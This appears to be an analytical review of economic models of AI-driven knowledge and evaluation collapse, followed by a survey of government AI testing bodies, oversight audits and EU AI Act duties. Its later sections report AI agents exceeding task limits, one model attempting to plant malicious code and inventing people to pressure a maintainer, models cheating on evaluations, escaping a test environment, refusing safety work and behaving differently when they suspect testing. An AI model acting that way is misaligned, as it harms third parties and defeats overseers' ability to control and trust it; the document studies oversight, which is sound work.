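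Suppose a small stock shrinks to a quarter of its size, so that the effort needed to maintain it falls to a sixteenth. If ε is 2, people's effort falls only to a quarter, so it catches up with the effort needed and the decline stops. If ε is 6, people's effort falls to a sixty-fourth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI advice lowers the level at which the stock of general knowledge settles. Above 4, the stock shrinks towards zero if it is below a tipping point. More accurate advice raises that tipping point, and if the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge collapses however large the stock was at the start.

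In this model, a government can sometimes reverse a collapse that is already under way. It could withhold AI advice while people rebuild the stock, then allow it again with a limit on its accuracy. This works if the stock is still above the tipping point that would apply without AI. Below that point, a ban alone would fail because it would not restore enough effort.

Some milder policies also help in the model. Sharing knowledge more widely makes collapse less likely, because each person's effort then helps more people. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, adds that where training is mandatory, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it. Requiring AI evaluators to practise, as pilots and reactor operators already must, could likewise keep their shared knowledge from disappearing.

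### Evidence for and against knowledge collapse

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the prediction of collapse depends. In their July 2026 critique, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most important gap. They expect the elasticity to vary between occupations, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and will keep learning even when AI answers well. An elasticity above 4 is also a demanding condition, because it means people would cut their effort by more than a third if the reward for it fell by 10 percent.

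The most direct evidence that people contribute less to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. The decline has continued since.

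This shows that programmers ask fewer questions in public, but it doesn't show that they know less. They may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis. If so, outsiders who used to learn from those discussions no longer can, but that move would be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, because the knowledge would still exist.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although the AlphaFold system has predicted protein structures that biologists everywhere can use. This is a fair criticism of the basic model, but Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a version in which AI produces general knowledge. In that version, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate advice on particular cases still lowers it. Which effect is stronger probably differs between fields. In mathematics, where a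 computer can check an AI's proofs, AI can add a great deal of reliable knowledge. This is harder in fields where checking is slow or expensive.

Another objection is that everyone in the model lives for one period and is then replaced at the same time. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that overlapping generations would change the main results. Older people who learned before AI could pass on what they know and slow the decline, though a fall in junior hiring would weaken this protection by leaving them fewer people to teach.

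Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how people respond to AI assistants by following teams that receive them at different times and counting each team's public contributions. Researchers would count people who contribute less separately from people who stop. The same method could work for AI evaluators, who add to public knowledge when they publish a new test or explain how they found a failure. An AI company could keep its own evaluators well trained and still publish less of what they learn. Its internal testing might not suffer, but regulators and independent testers would have less to learn from.

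## An economic model in which lost evaluation capacity cannot be rebuilt

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, suspending AI advice can sometimes restore shared knowledge, because people who can no longer ask an AI have their own reasons to learn again. Recovery could be harder if a society had also lost the ability to judge which knowledge is worth keeping. Nguyen models that ability as a stock that declines unless people maintain it, and looks for conditions under which nobody can rebuild it.

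### Two kinds of knowledge

Nguyen divides knowledge into two stocks. Frontier knowledge, F, consists of new and well-verified contributions. Derivative knowledge, R, recombines what already exists and includes AI-generated text. Data quality is the frontier share of the total:

Q = F / (F + R).

The simulation starts in late 2024 with Q at 0.85, so 15 percent of the stock is derivative.

Researchers need good data to make discoveries. In the baseline, their productivity at the frontier is proportional to Q², so they work at 72 percent of their potential when Q is 0.85 and at 25 percent when it is 0.50. Frontier knowledge also goes out of date, at 2 percent a year. If G is the rate at which it would grow with perfect data, before this loss, growth stops when G × Q² equals 0.02. This gives a threshold for data quality:

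Q† = √(0.02 / G).

If G is 8 percent, for example, the threshold is 0.5. When Q is below the threshold, frontier knowledge shrinks while derivative knowledge keeps growing, so Q falls further. Nguyen calls this the derivative trap.

AI lowers Q because the model assumes that AI helps recombination more than discovery. Doubling AI capacity raises derivative output by 74 percent but frontier output by only 23 percent. Developers then train AI on the extra derivative material, which raises AI capacity again. Some researchers also switch to derivative work, where AI now makes them more productive.

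### The ability to tell them apart

Epistemic capital, E, measures how well a society can distinguish frontier from derivative knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its public part includes peer review, shared benchmarks and detection tools that anyone can use. In the baseline, public E changes each year by

0.10 × √L × Q^1.5 − (0.03 + 0.05(1 − Q)) × E,

where L is the share of the workforce doing public evaluation. The workforce in this model consists only of people in research, evaluation and education. The first term is what evaluators add, and the second is what the society loses. Low data quality does harm in both, because evaluators learn from worse material and have more derivative work to sort through.

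Suppose nobody does public evaluation, E starts at 0.70 and Q stays at 0.85. E then declines at a rate of 3.75 percent a year and is about 0.48 after ten years. If Q stayed at 0.50 instead, the rate would be 5.5 percent and E would fall to about 0.40.

In the model, nobody in an unregulated market contributes to public evaluation, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, and each firm or researcher is too small to make a noticeable difference. Firms do build private tools to check their own products, because customers pay more for certified work. But they earn nothing by improving everyone else's judgement, and in the simulation these tools delay the trap by only about 2.3 years.

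### When screening stops working

A government can raise Q by screening, in which evaluators examine derivative material and move whatever they verify into the frontier stock. Nguyen notes that this certifies existing work and does not create new ideas. If evaluators with accuracy s screen as much as they can, they raise Q by 0.10 × s × (1 − Q) a year.

At the threshold Q†, frontier knowledge has stopped growing. If derivative knowledge grows at a rate g, Q falls by Q†(1 − Q†)g a year without screening. Screening can offset this only if

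s ≥ Q† × g / 0.10.

With Q† at 0.5 and derivative knowledge growing by 14 percent a year, evaluators need an accuracy of 70 percent. If growth exceeds 20 percent, even perfect accuracy is not enough. Since accuracy depends on E, screening cannot stop the decline if E is below a minimum level, which Nguyen writes as E†. More powerful AI makes derivative knowledge grow faster, which raises E† while E is falling.

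The two thresholds divide the economy's path into three regions. The years show when it enters each one if nobody intervenes.

| Region | Data quality | Evaluation capacity | Entered in year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governable growth | Above Q† | Above E† | 0 |
| Governance trap | Above Q† | Below E† | 15.1 |
| Full trap | Below Q† | Below E† | 24.0 |

Evaluation capacity crosses its threshold first because it starts to shrink immediately, whereas data quality falls only as derivative knowledge outgrows frontier knowledge. Nguyen describes the nine years between the two crossings as a period when the economy looks governable but is not.

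An appendix to the paper describes a way to recover during those nine years. Data quality is still fairly high then, so a government that moved enough people into evaluation could rebuild E and then start screening. The region that Nguyen calls the governance trap is therefore not a trap in the strict sense, and only the full trap could be one.

### Why innovation can still look healthy

Official measures of innovation depend on the same evaluators. As E falls, they mistake more derivative work for new work, and the measured frontier share becomes

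Q + (1 − Q) × e^(−1.2E).

At the start, Q is 0.85, E is 0.70, and the measured share is 91 percent. If Q later falls to 0.50 and E to 0.25, the measured share falls to 87 percent. The true share has then fallen by 35 percentage points, but the measured share has fallen by about 4.

Nguyen reports that when Q crosses its threshold, measured frontier growth is 2.7 percent a year and true growth is about −1 percent. The model defines the threshold as the point where true growth is zero, so the second figure should be zero. Even then, measured growth would still be positive, and people relying on it would not see that true growth had stopped.

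This argument does not depend on the rest of the model. Any agency that relies on expert judgement to measure quality can miss a decline in the experts' ability. It could check by giving the experts some items whose origin it already knows, much as an organisation can plant errors to test its overseers.

### The order of policies

Nguyen argues that governments should first pay for public evaluation, then require screening, then subsidise new research, and only then restrict the use of copyrighted material to train AI. Screening is inaccurate without capable evaluators. Without screening, research subsidies also pay for derivative work that nobody can distinguish from discoveries.

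| Policy | Long-run Q | Long-run E | Gain in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.02 | – |
| Screening only | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.8% |
| Screening and evaluation | 0.30 | 0.17 | 3.9% |
| All policies, within limits seen in practice | 0.31 | 0.18 | 4.2% |
| All policies, without those limits | 0.62 | 0.55 | 6.8% |

Without any policy, people would need 6.8 percent more consumption every year to be as well off as under the best policy. Evaluation alone would be worth 1.5 percent, and combining it with screening is worth more than the two separately.

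The practical limits allow at most 5 percent of the workforce to do public evaluation. Under those limits, frontier knowledge still shrinks by 1 percent a year. Each year of delay costs about 0.3 percent of consumption before the first crossing and about 0.5 percent after it.

### What would make the loss permanent

Nguyen calls the full trap "absorbing", which means that once an economy enters it, no policy can bring evaluation capacity back above its threshold. This happens if even the greatest possible effort to train evaluators adds less capacity than the economy loses.

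The result depends heavily on the exponent on Q in the equation for E, which measures how much evaluators' training suffers from bad data. Nguyen sets it at 1.5 and finds that the trap is no longer absorbing when the exponent is lowered to 0.5. If Q falls from 0.85 to 0.50, training becomes 55 percent less productive with the higher exponent but only 23 percent less with the lower one.

Whether the loss is permanent also depends on how many people a society can assign to evaluation. The next table shows the lowest data quality at which the society could still hold E at 0.41, a threshold implied by one of Nguyen's calculations. The table leaves out private tools and assumes that the threshold does not rise.

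| Share of workforce evaluating | Lowest Q, if training depends strongly on data (1.5) | Lowest Q, if it depends weakly (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.39 | 0.09 |

With Q at 0.65, a society that could assign only 5 percent of its workforce to evaluation would be unable to rebuild lost evaluation capacity, while one that could assign 20 percent would be able to. Whether the first society is in a governance trap depends on whether policy can move more people into evaluation.

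It is unclear whether the baseline trap is absorbing at all. Nguyen calculates that the exponent has to exceed 0.73, which 1.5 easily does. But the formula, with the values printed beside it, gives

ln(0.03 × 1 / 0.10) / ln(0.65) ≈ 2.8.

By that test, the baseline economy could still rebuild its capacity when it enters the full trap. The 0.65 is the highest value of Q† that Nguyen gives in the proof, but the discussion of the results puts Q† at about 0.25. With 0.25, the formula gives about 0.87 and the trap is absorbing. The paper's central result therefore depends on which value is right.

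Even if the proof is right that the trap is absorbing, it assumes that derivative knowledge keeps growing, and a government could try to stop that growth. In the model, derivative knowledge goes out of date at 5 percent a year and frontier knowledge at 2 percent, so if all derivative work stopped, Q would rise without any screening. Starting at 0.25, it would reach 0.50 in about 37 years if researchers discovered nothing, and in about 22 years if they discovered enough to keep frontier knowledge constant. A complete halt would be drastic, since derivative work includes useful things such as textbooks, but it is similar to the pause in AI advice that Acemoglu and colleagues consider. Because the proof leaves out this option, its claim that "no feasible policy" works applies only to the policies it covers.

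The full trap also disappears if researchers have enough sources of insight other than the written record. The baseline assumes that frontier research would produce nothing if Q were zero. If researchers kept 8 percent of their productivity through experiments, direct observation and conversation, Q† would fall to zero and frontier knowledge would never enter its downward spiral. A laboratory science should meet that condition easily, but it may be harder to meet in fields that work mainly from texts.

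### How robust the timing is

The crossing times vary a good deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the baseline | First crossing (years) | Second crossing (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 24.0 |
| AI favours recombination less | 19.4 | 30.8 |
| AI favours recombination more | 11.2 | 18.6 |
| Base loss of capacity is 2% a year, not 3% | 19.8 | 24.0 |
| Bad data does not speed up the loss of capacity | 22.9 | 24.0 |
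| Research keeps 8% of its productivity without good data | 15.1 | Never |

Evaluation capacity always crosses its threshold first, but the nine-year gap depends mostly on the assumption that bad data speeds up the loss. Without that assumption, the gap shrinks to about a year.

The figure of 22.9 years seems to contradict the paper's proof that evaluation capacity crosses first, in which Nguyen calculates that a constant loss of 3 percent a year would bring the crossing within 18.2 years. Starting from 0.70, public E would be about 0.41 after 18.2 years and 0.35 after 22.9. Private tools may explain the difference. If firms' own capacity were about 0.05 at that point, public capacity could fall to 0.35 before the total dropped below 0.41. The 18.2 years would then be a limit only for an economy without private tools. Under either figure, the crossing comes before year 24.

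### Results that do not fit the equations

The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile. Nguyen derives screening accuracy from signal detection as s = Φ(c√E), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value and c measures how easy it is to tell the two kinds of work apart. A single value of c should fit every case, but the three reported accuracies imply values of about 1.0, 0.7 and 1.7.

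| Situation | E | Accuracy reported | Accuracy if c is always 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the simulation | 0.70 | 80% | 80% |
| Screening only | 0.02 | 54% | 56% |
| Screening and evaluation | 0.17 | 76% | 66% |

If c is constant, paying for evaluation raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points instead of 22. This improvement is the main reason for funding evaluation first, so the benefit of the recommended order may be smaller than reported.

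The formula also gives an evaluator with no ability an accuracy of 50 percent, because a guesser is right half the time, but the proof of the threshold assumes zero. If correct guesses counted, screening at random would improve data quality, and a threshold would exist only if evaluators needed an accuracy above 50 percent. With derivative knowledge growing at the 4.1 percent a year that Nguyen reports for the long run, they would never need more than 41 percent. Growth may be faster around the crossing, but the paper gives no figure. Subtracting wrong decisions from right ones would solve the problem, but it would also make screening weaker from the start, since an accuracy of 80 percent would count as 60.

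A more serious problem is that the estimated welfare cost is probably too high. In the model, frontier knowledge goes out of date at 2 percent a year and researchers cannot produce a negative amount of it, so it cannot shrink by more than 2 percent a year. Yet Nguyen reports that it shrinks by 3.4 percent a year in the long run without policy. This discrepancy affects the welfare estimate through slower growth, which accounts for 4.2 of the 6.8 percentage points of the cost. Only a new simulation could show the size of the error.

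The policy scenarios also need many evaluators. Under the equation for E, keeping E at 0.55 with Q at 0.62, as in the best scenario, requires about 30 percent of the workforce to be evaluators. Keeping E at 0.18 with Q at 0.31 requires about 45 percent, but the scenario with those values allows only 5 percent.

These problems do not refute the general mechanism. A society could still lose evaluators faster than it trains them, and bad data could still make training worse. But the dates and percentages should not guide policy until someone has rerun the simulation.

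### Screening knowledge and supervising AI

The evaluators in this model sort documents, but they do not test what an AI system can do, monitor it or stop it. A society could be very good at identifying AI-generated papers and still fail to notice an agent weakening its own safeguards. It could also have engineers who test AI systems well even while it is flooded with derivative papers.

The model applies to AI oversight to the extent that overseers learn from the written record. A regulator who judges safety cases by reading published research could be misled if much of that research were unreliable. But a tester who runs experiments on an AI system gets evidence directly from it, and a radiologist can compare a reading with a later biopsy. For people like these, the exponent on Q is probably low, so lost capacity could be rebuilt. No study has measured that exponent for evaluators of AI.

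### Assumptions that conflict with the evidence

Universities, charities and governments fund some public evaluation, and conferences require authors to review one another's papers. In the model, if 5 percent of the workforce did public evaluation and Q stayed at 0.85, E would settle at about 0.47, above the threshold of 0.41. About 4 percent would be just enough to reach the threshold. The prediction of zero public evaluation is still a useful warning that markets will supply too little, but the result that E crosses the threshold in year 15 depends on there being literally none.

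The model also leaves out imported expertise, which Nguyen considers its most restrictive simplification. With imports, a country could have high evaluation capacity despite low data quality, a fourth region that the equations rule out. A single agency can import expertise even more easily, by hiring from elsewhere. Assuming no imports makes more sense for the world as a whole, because if every country lost its evaluators at once, none could import them.

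Nguyen also assumes that AI helps recombination much more than discovery, and sets the strengths of these effects at 0.8 and 0.3. The paper attributes these values to a 2020 study of industrial robots and jobs, which did not measure how AI affects research. The AI-assisted proofs of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct, cast doubt on this assumption. If AI helped discovery at least as much as recombination, the feedback would reverse and Q would rise.

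Those proofs show that a single pair of values cannot describe every field. They come from a field where computers can check the results, so they do not show that AI now favours discovery in medicine or economics. Kallel and El Louadi raise a related objection to the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. People whom AI relieves of routine work may spend the time on harder problems and publish what they learn. Researchers could do the same here, in which case AI would draw them towards the frontier instead of away from it.

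### What the calibration measures

Some of the data behind the model's key values measure something other than lost ability. Nguyen estimates how much evaluation depends on data quality from the declining accuracy of tools that detect AI-generated text. But those tools did worse mainly because developers had calibrated them on older models and newer models write differently, not because anyone had trained them on worse data. Their decline is therefore evidence of an oversight gap rather than of the erosion the model describes.

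The loss rate is based on data from a group of microbiology journals, whose editors contacted 4.8 potential reviewers per manuscript in 2016 and 6.8 in 2022. Nguyen interprets this as a fall in evaluation capacity and derives a base loss of 2 to 4 percent a year. But if capacity is inversely proportional to the number of invitations needed, the figures imply a loss of about 5.8 percent a year. Scientists may also have declined invitations because they were busy, without having become worse at reviewing.

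A third comparison fails more clearly. With the baseline values, a piece of derivative work is found after 14.7 years on average. Journals that published randomly generated papers retracted them after a median of about 550 days, or 1.5 years. Nguyen replies that these were unusually obvious cases and that more sophisticated AI-generated work could escape detection for much longer. This is plausible, but it also means that the retraction data cannot confirm the model's estimate.

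### When other models produce a trap

Other models of AI and human knowledge produce a trap only under some conditions. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, even a large stock of knowledge collapses, but only if people's effort is very elastic and the accuracy of AI advice exceeds a threshold. Sharing knowledge more widely raises that threshold, but slowly. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people who pool their knowledge raises it by the same amount.

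Jolakoski and colleagues model how AI affects people's ability to reason about new problems and their accumulated knowledge. When reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, the healthy stable state disappears. Under other conditions, reasoning and knowledge rise and fall in a repeating cycle. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models human skill, AI skill, demand for AI answers, and the size and quality of a shared archive. Depending on the conditions, the archive can grow, stagnate, collapse or recover after a decline.

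A temporary fall in skill or knowledge is compatible with most of these outcomes, so observing such a fall would not show which model is right. The models differ in what rebuilding depends on, as did the two institutions whose capacity fell identically for ten years. For AI evaluators, the most useful evidence would be how training changes when experts become scarce. An agency could check its records to see whether trainees took longer to become competent, or missed more planted errors, in years when it had fewer experienced staff. If trainees did about as well in those years as in others, the agency could probably recover from a loss of experts. If they did much worse, it would have reason to find outside instructors before more of its own staff left.

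## Technical staff and testing capacity in government

Most government agencies that test advanced AI are too new to have long records of how training changes when experts are scarce, but their staff numbers, budgets and legal powers show whether governments are gaining or losing the ability to evaluate AI. The best-known agencies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the European Union's AI Office, and the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

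### Staff and budgets since 2023

The UK founded AISI in 2023. According to progress reports on its website, AISI added 23 researchers in the four months to February 2024 and had a technical team of more than 30 by that May. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put AISI's staff at about 250 in August 2025, 90 of them technical.

The AI Office opened in June 2024. A year later, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* reported that it had more than 100 experts. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, cites a more recent official figure of over 140 staff, and the trade site Forkast has since reported a total of roughly 165.

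| | AISI, technical staff | AI Office, all staff |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Not yet open |
| Mid-2025 | About 90 | More than 100 |
| Latest | More than 100 | 140 to 165 |

The columns are not comparable because the AI Office's total includes lawyers, economists and assistants. Just over 40 of its staff work in the AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the safety unit's staff.

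The American centre is in a weaker position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million. Even the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre could use more resources.

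The centre has also lost people. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials will move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Some observers hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear political pressure on its findings. Any extra money is unlikely to come from Kratsios's office, which has a budget of $8 million a year (House Science Committee, 2026).

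Other countries also spend less than the UK. Canada gave its institute C$50 million for its first five years. But small institutes can get some of what they lack from others. Nine countries, including Kenya and Japan, and the EU belong to an international network that completed its first shared guidance on testing in July, as described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members therefore do not each have to invent their own methods.

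Low pay makes it hard for all these government bodies to recruit. In 2025, AISI advertised technical posts with total packages of £65,000 to £145,000, while Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in the United States with salaries starting above $300,000. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $195,000. The AI Office can also hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Transformer reports that this has slowed hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates.

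### Legal powers and access to models

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the office can demand documents, evaluate a model, require access to it, order changes and impose fines. It can also make a company withdraw a model from the European market. Companies whose models were on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

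The Office may still not know when to use these powers. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Forkast reports that the Office issued no fines in the first month of enforcement, but a month is too short to judge a regulator. The Office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff at the time.

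AISI relies on agreements with companies, and wrote in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it was not seeking to impose requirements on them. Voluntary access can still be extensive. Companies let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and it has tested unreleased models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. But a company could withdraw its cooperation just when a test matters most.

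The American centre also depends on voluntary cooperation, and the public now sees less of what it learns. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter, dated 26 June, asking about reports that the centre had instructions to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November, ABC News described it as having stopped publishing its research. Some work has still appeared. In July, AISI published a joint assessment with the centre of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber abilities. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

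Testing guidance helps other evaluators, but it does not include results for particular American models. The centre may still be testing those models and sharing the results inside government, in which case officials still have the capacity to test but the public can no longer check it.

### What AISI has tested

AISI's publications from 2026 show that a government can test leading models competently. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. It also found that models with downloadable weights lagged behind closed ones in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in most of 2025. It also tested the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems.

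Some of this work checks the tests themselves. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who did not look for cheating could have credited a model with a skill it had not used. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, in the role of coding assistants at an AI company, would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do the work.

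*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) described AISI's staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google, trying to get past a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a biological weapon.

However, readers can learn little from a list of published tests about what AISI missed or how often a company changed a model because of its findings. AISI also chooses what to publish. An incident in its own laboratory gives a more detailed and less flattering picture.

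### The July incident

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the AI agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the companies' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in ten of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations.

Nine of those ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. In the worst case, the model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

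AISI responded with considerable skill. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They searched all 122 transcripts with automated tools and by hand, told those affected, and published an account a week later.

But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring this evaluation as it ran. Some task instructions were also misconfigured, which made it appear to the agent that it could succeed only by exceeding the intended limits. This does not fully explain what happened, since an agent behaved the same way in some runs with complete instructions.

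AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. As the models improved, precautions that had been adequate no longer were, so an oversight gap could open without staff losing any skill. This happened at one of the best-resourced overseers in the world, and an alert volunteer with no connection to AISI helped limit the damage.

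AISI also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most activity only around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agency with one main testing team and no substitute loses much of its capacity during such a pause, even if all its staff are still at work.

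### What the October investigation found

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had done this. One explanation was that it had mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character in the exercise. If so, clearer evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing what the model knew. On long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's history into a summary, which the agent then works from. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue while another AI simulated the internet, so its actions had no real-world effects. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

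After about four such additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but even with 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A regulator who had only interviewed the model would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion. The same mismatch appeared in six of the seven models tested, though in some it depended on how the researchers worded the question. Finding the mismatch required people who could rebuild a realistic situation, run it many times and read the model's reasoning, and a company willing to give them access to that reasoning. Anthropic analysed the incident in parallel and shared its findings.

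Models that recognised they were being tested also complicated the investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not trust the results. A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. More staff would help AISI build better simulations, but it is not known whether any number of staff would be enough.

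### Audits of ordinary government departments

Most officials who oversee AI work outside specialist institutes, in departments that use it to process benefit claims, screen travellers or answer letters. Auditors have looked at whether these departments are prepared.

In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had given complete information about every use. An agency without a complete list of its AI systems cannot be sure that each one has a competent overseer.

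A GAO report the following September was more favourable, finding that agencies had met all 13 of the AI management and staffing requirements it examined from a 2023 presidential order. But many of these involved setting up groups, publishing guidance or planning recruitment, so meeting them did not show that officials could catch an AI's mistakes. GAO later found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies had meanwhile nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

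The federal government recruited more than 200 AI specialists under the 2023 order. In early 2025, the new administration dismissed many recent hires across the government and closed 18F, a team of about 90 technologists who built software for other agencies. In December 2025, it announced a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms. The programme may restore staff numbers, but people who leave after two years have little time to pass on what they learned.

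British government departments were short of technical skills before most of them used much AI. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, when 37 percent had deployed AI, usually for only one or two uses. Seventy percent said a lack of skills was a barrier to using AI. A parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. AI cannot have eroded skills that departments never had, and the usual explanation for the shortage is that the private sector pays more.

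### Green's review of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from several countries to examine whether having a person oversee a government algorithm does any good. Some policies banned fully automated decisions, some allowed officials to overrule the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

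Green made two objections to these policies. The first was that, on the available evidence, people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, overrule its good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. The second was that requiring oversight that does not work makes a faulty algorithm look safe and shifts the blame for its errors from whoever chose it to the official who failed to catch them.

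Green proposed moving the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Later writers have mostly accepted the evidence but disagreed about the remedy. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), treats overseers as fallible, as democracies treat politicians, and recommends similar protections, such as limited terms, shared decisions and outside review. Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can be effective when the overseer can change the outcome, can understand the situation, has enough self-control and wants to do the job properly. An agency can work to meet these conditions, whereas Green's first objection might lead it to abandon human oversight altogether.

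Green's evidence came largely from people using existing tools with whatever training they had. It shows that appointing an overseer is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that training and better design would also fail. His remedy also needs experts, because someone in government has to judge whether an agency's study of its own overseers is sound. A department that cannot recruit a data analyst will struggle to do that.

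### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies and public bodies to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who operate AI know enough about it for their role. In 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a softer duty on governments to encourage such training.

Article 14 applies to the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or deciding who gets benefits. They have to design each system so that a person can:

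- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse that output, or stop the system.

For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with the authority to act, to support those staff, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

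The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that would explain how to comply were not ready. National regulators, who will do most of the enforcement, were not ready either. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market surveillance.

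Even a well-staffed regulator will find compliance hard to test, because the Act requires competence without setting a level of performance. An inspector can check that an official attended a course, and can see from the logs how often the official overruled the AI, but that number can be misleading.

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 20 wrong. Elena and Tomas each overrule it 20 times. The AI is wrong in 15 of the cases Elena overrules and in none of the cases Tomas overrules.

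| | Times overruled | Errors left in the 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0 | 20 |
| Elena | 20 | 10 |
| Tomas | 20 | 40 |

The logs would show the same rate for both officials, although Elena halved the errors and Tomas doubled them. An inspector could tell the two apart only by deciding the claims again from scratch, and would come across only one of the AI's errors in every 50 files. The inspector would also need to know benefit law better than Elena does.

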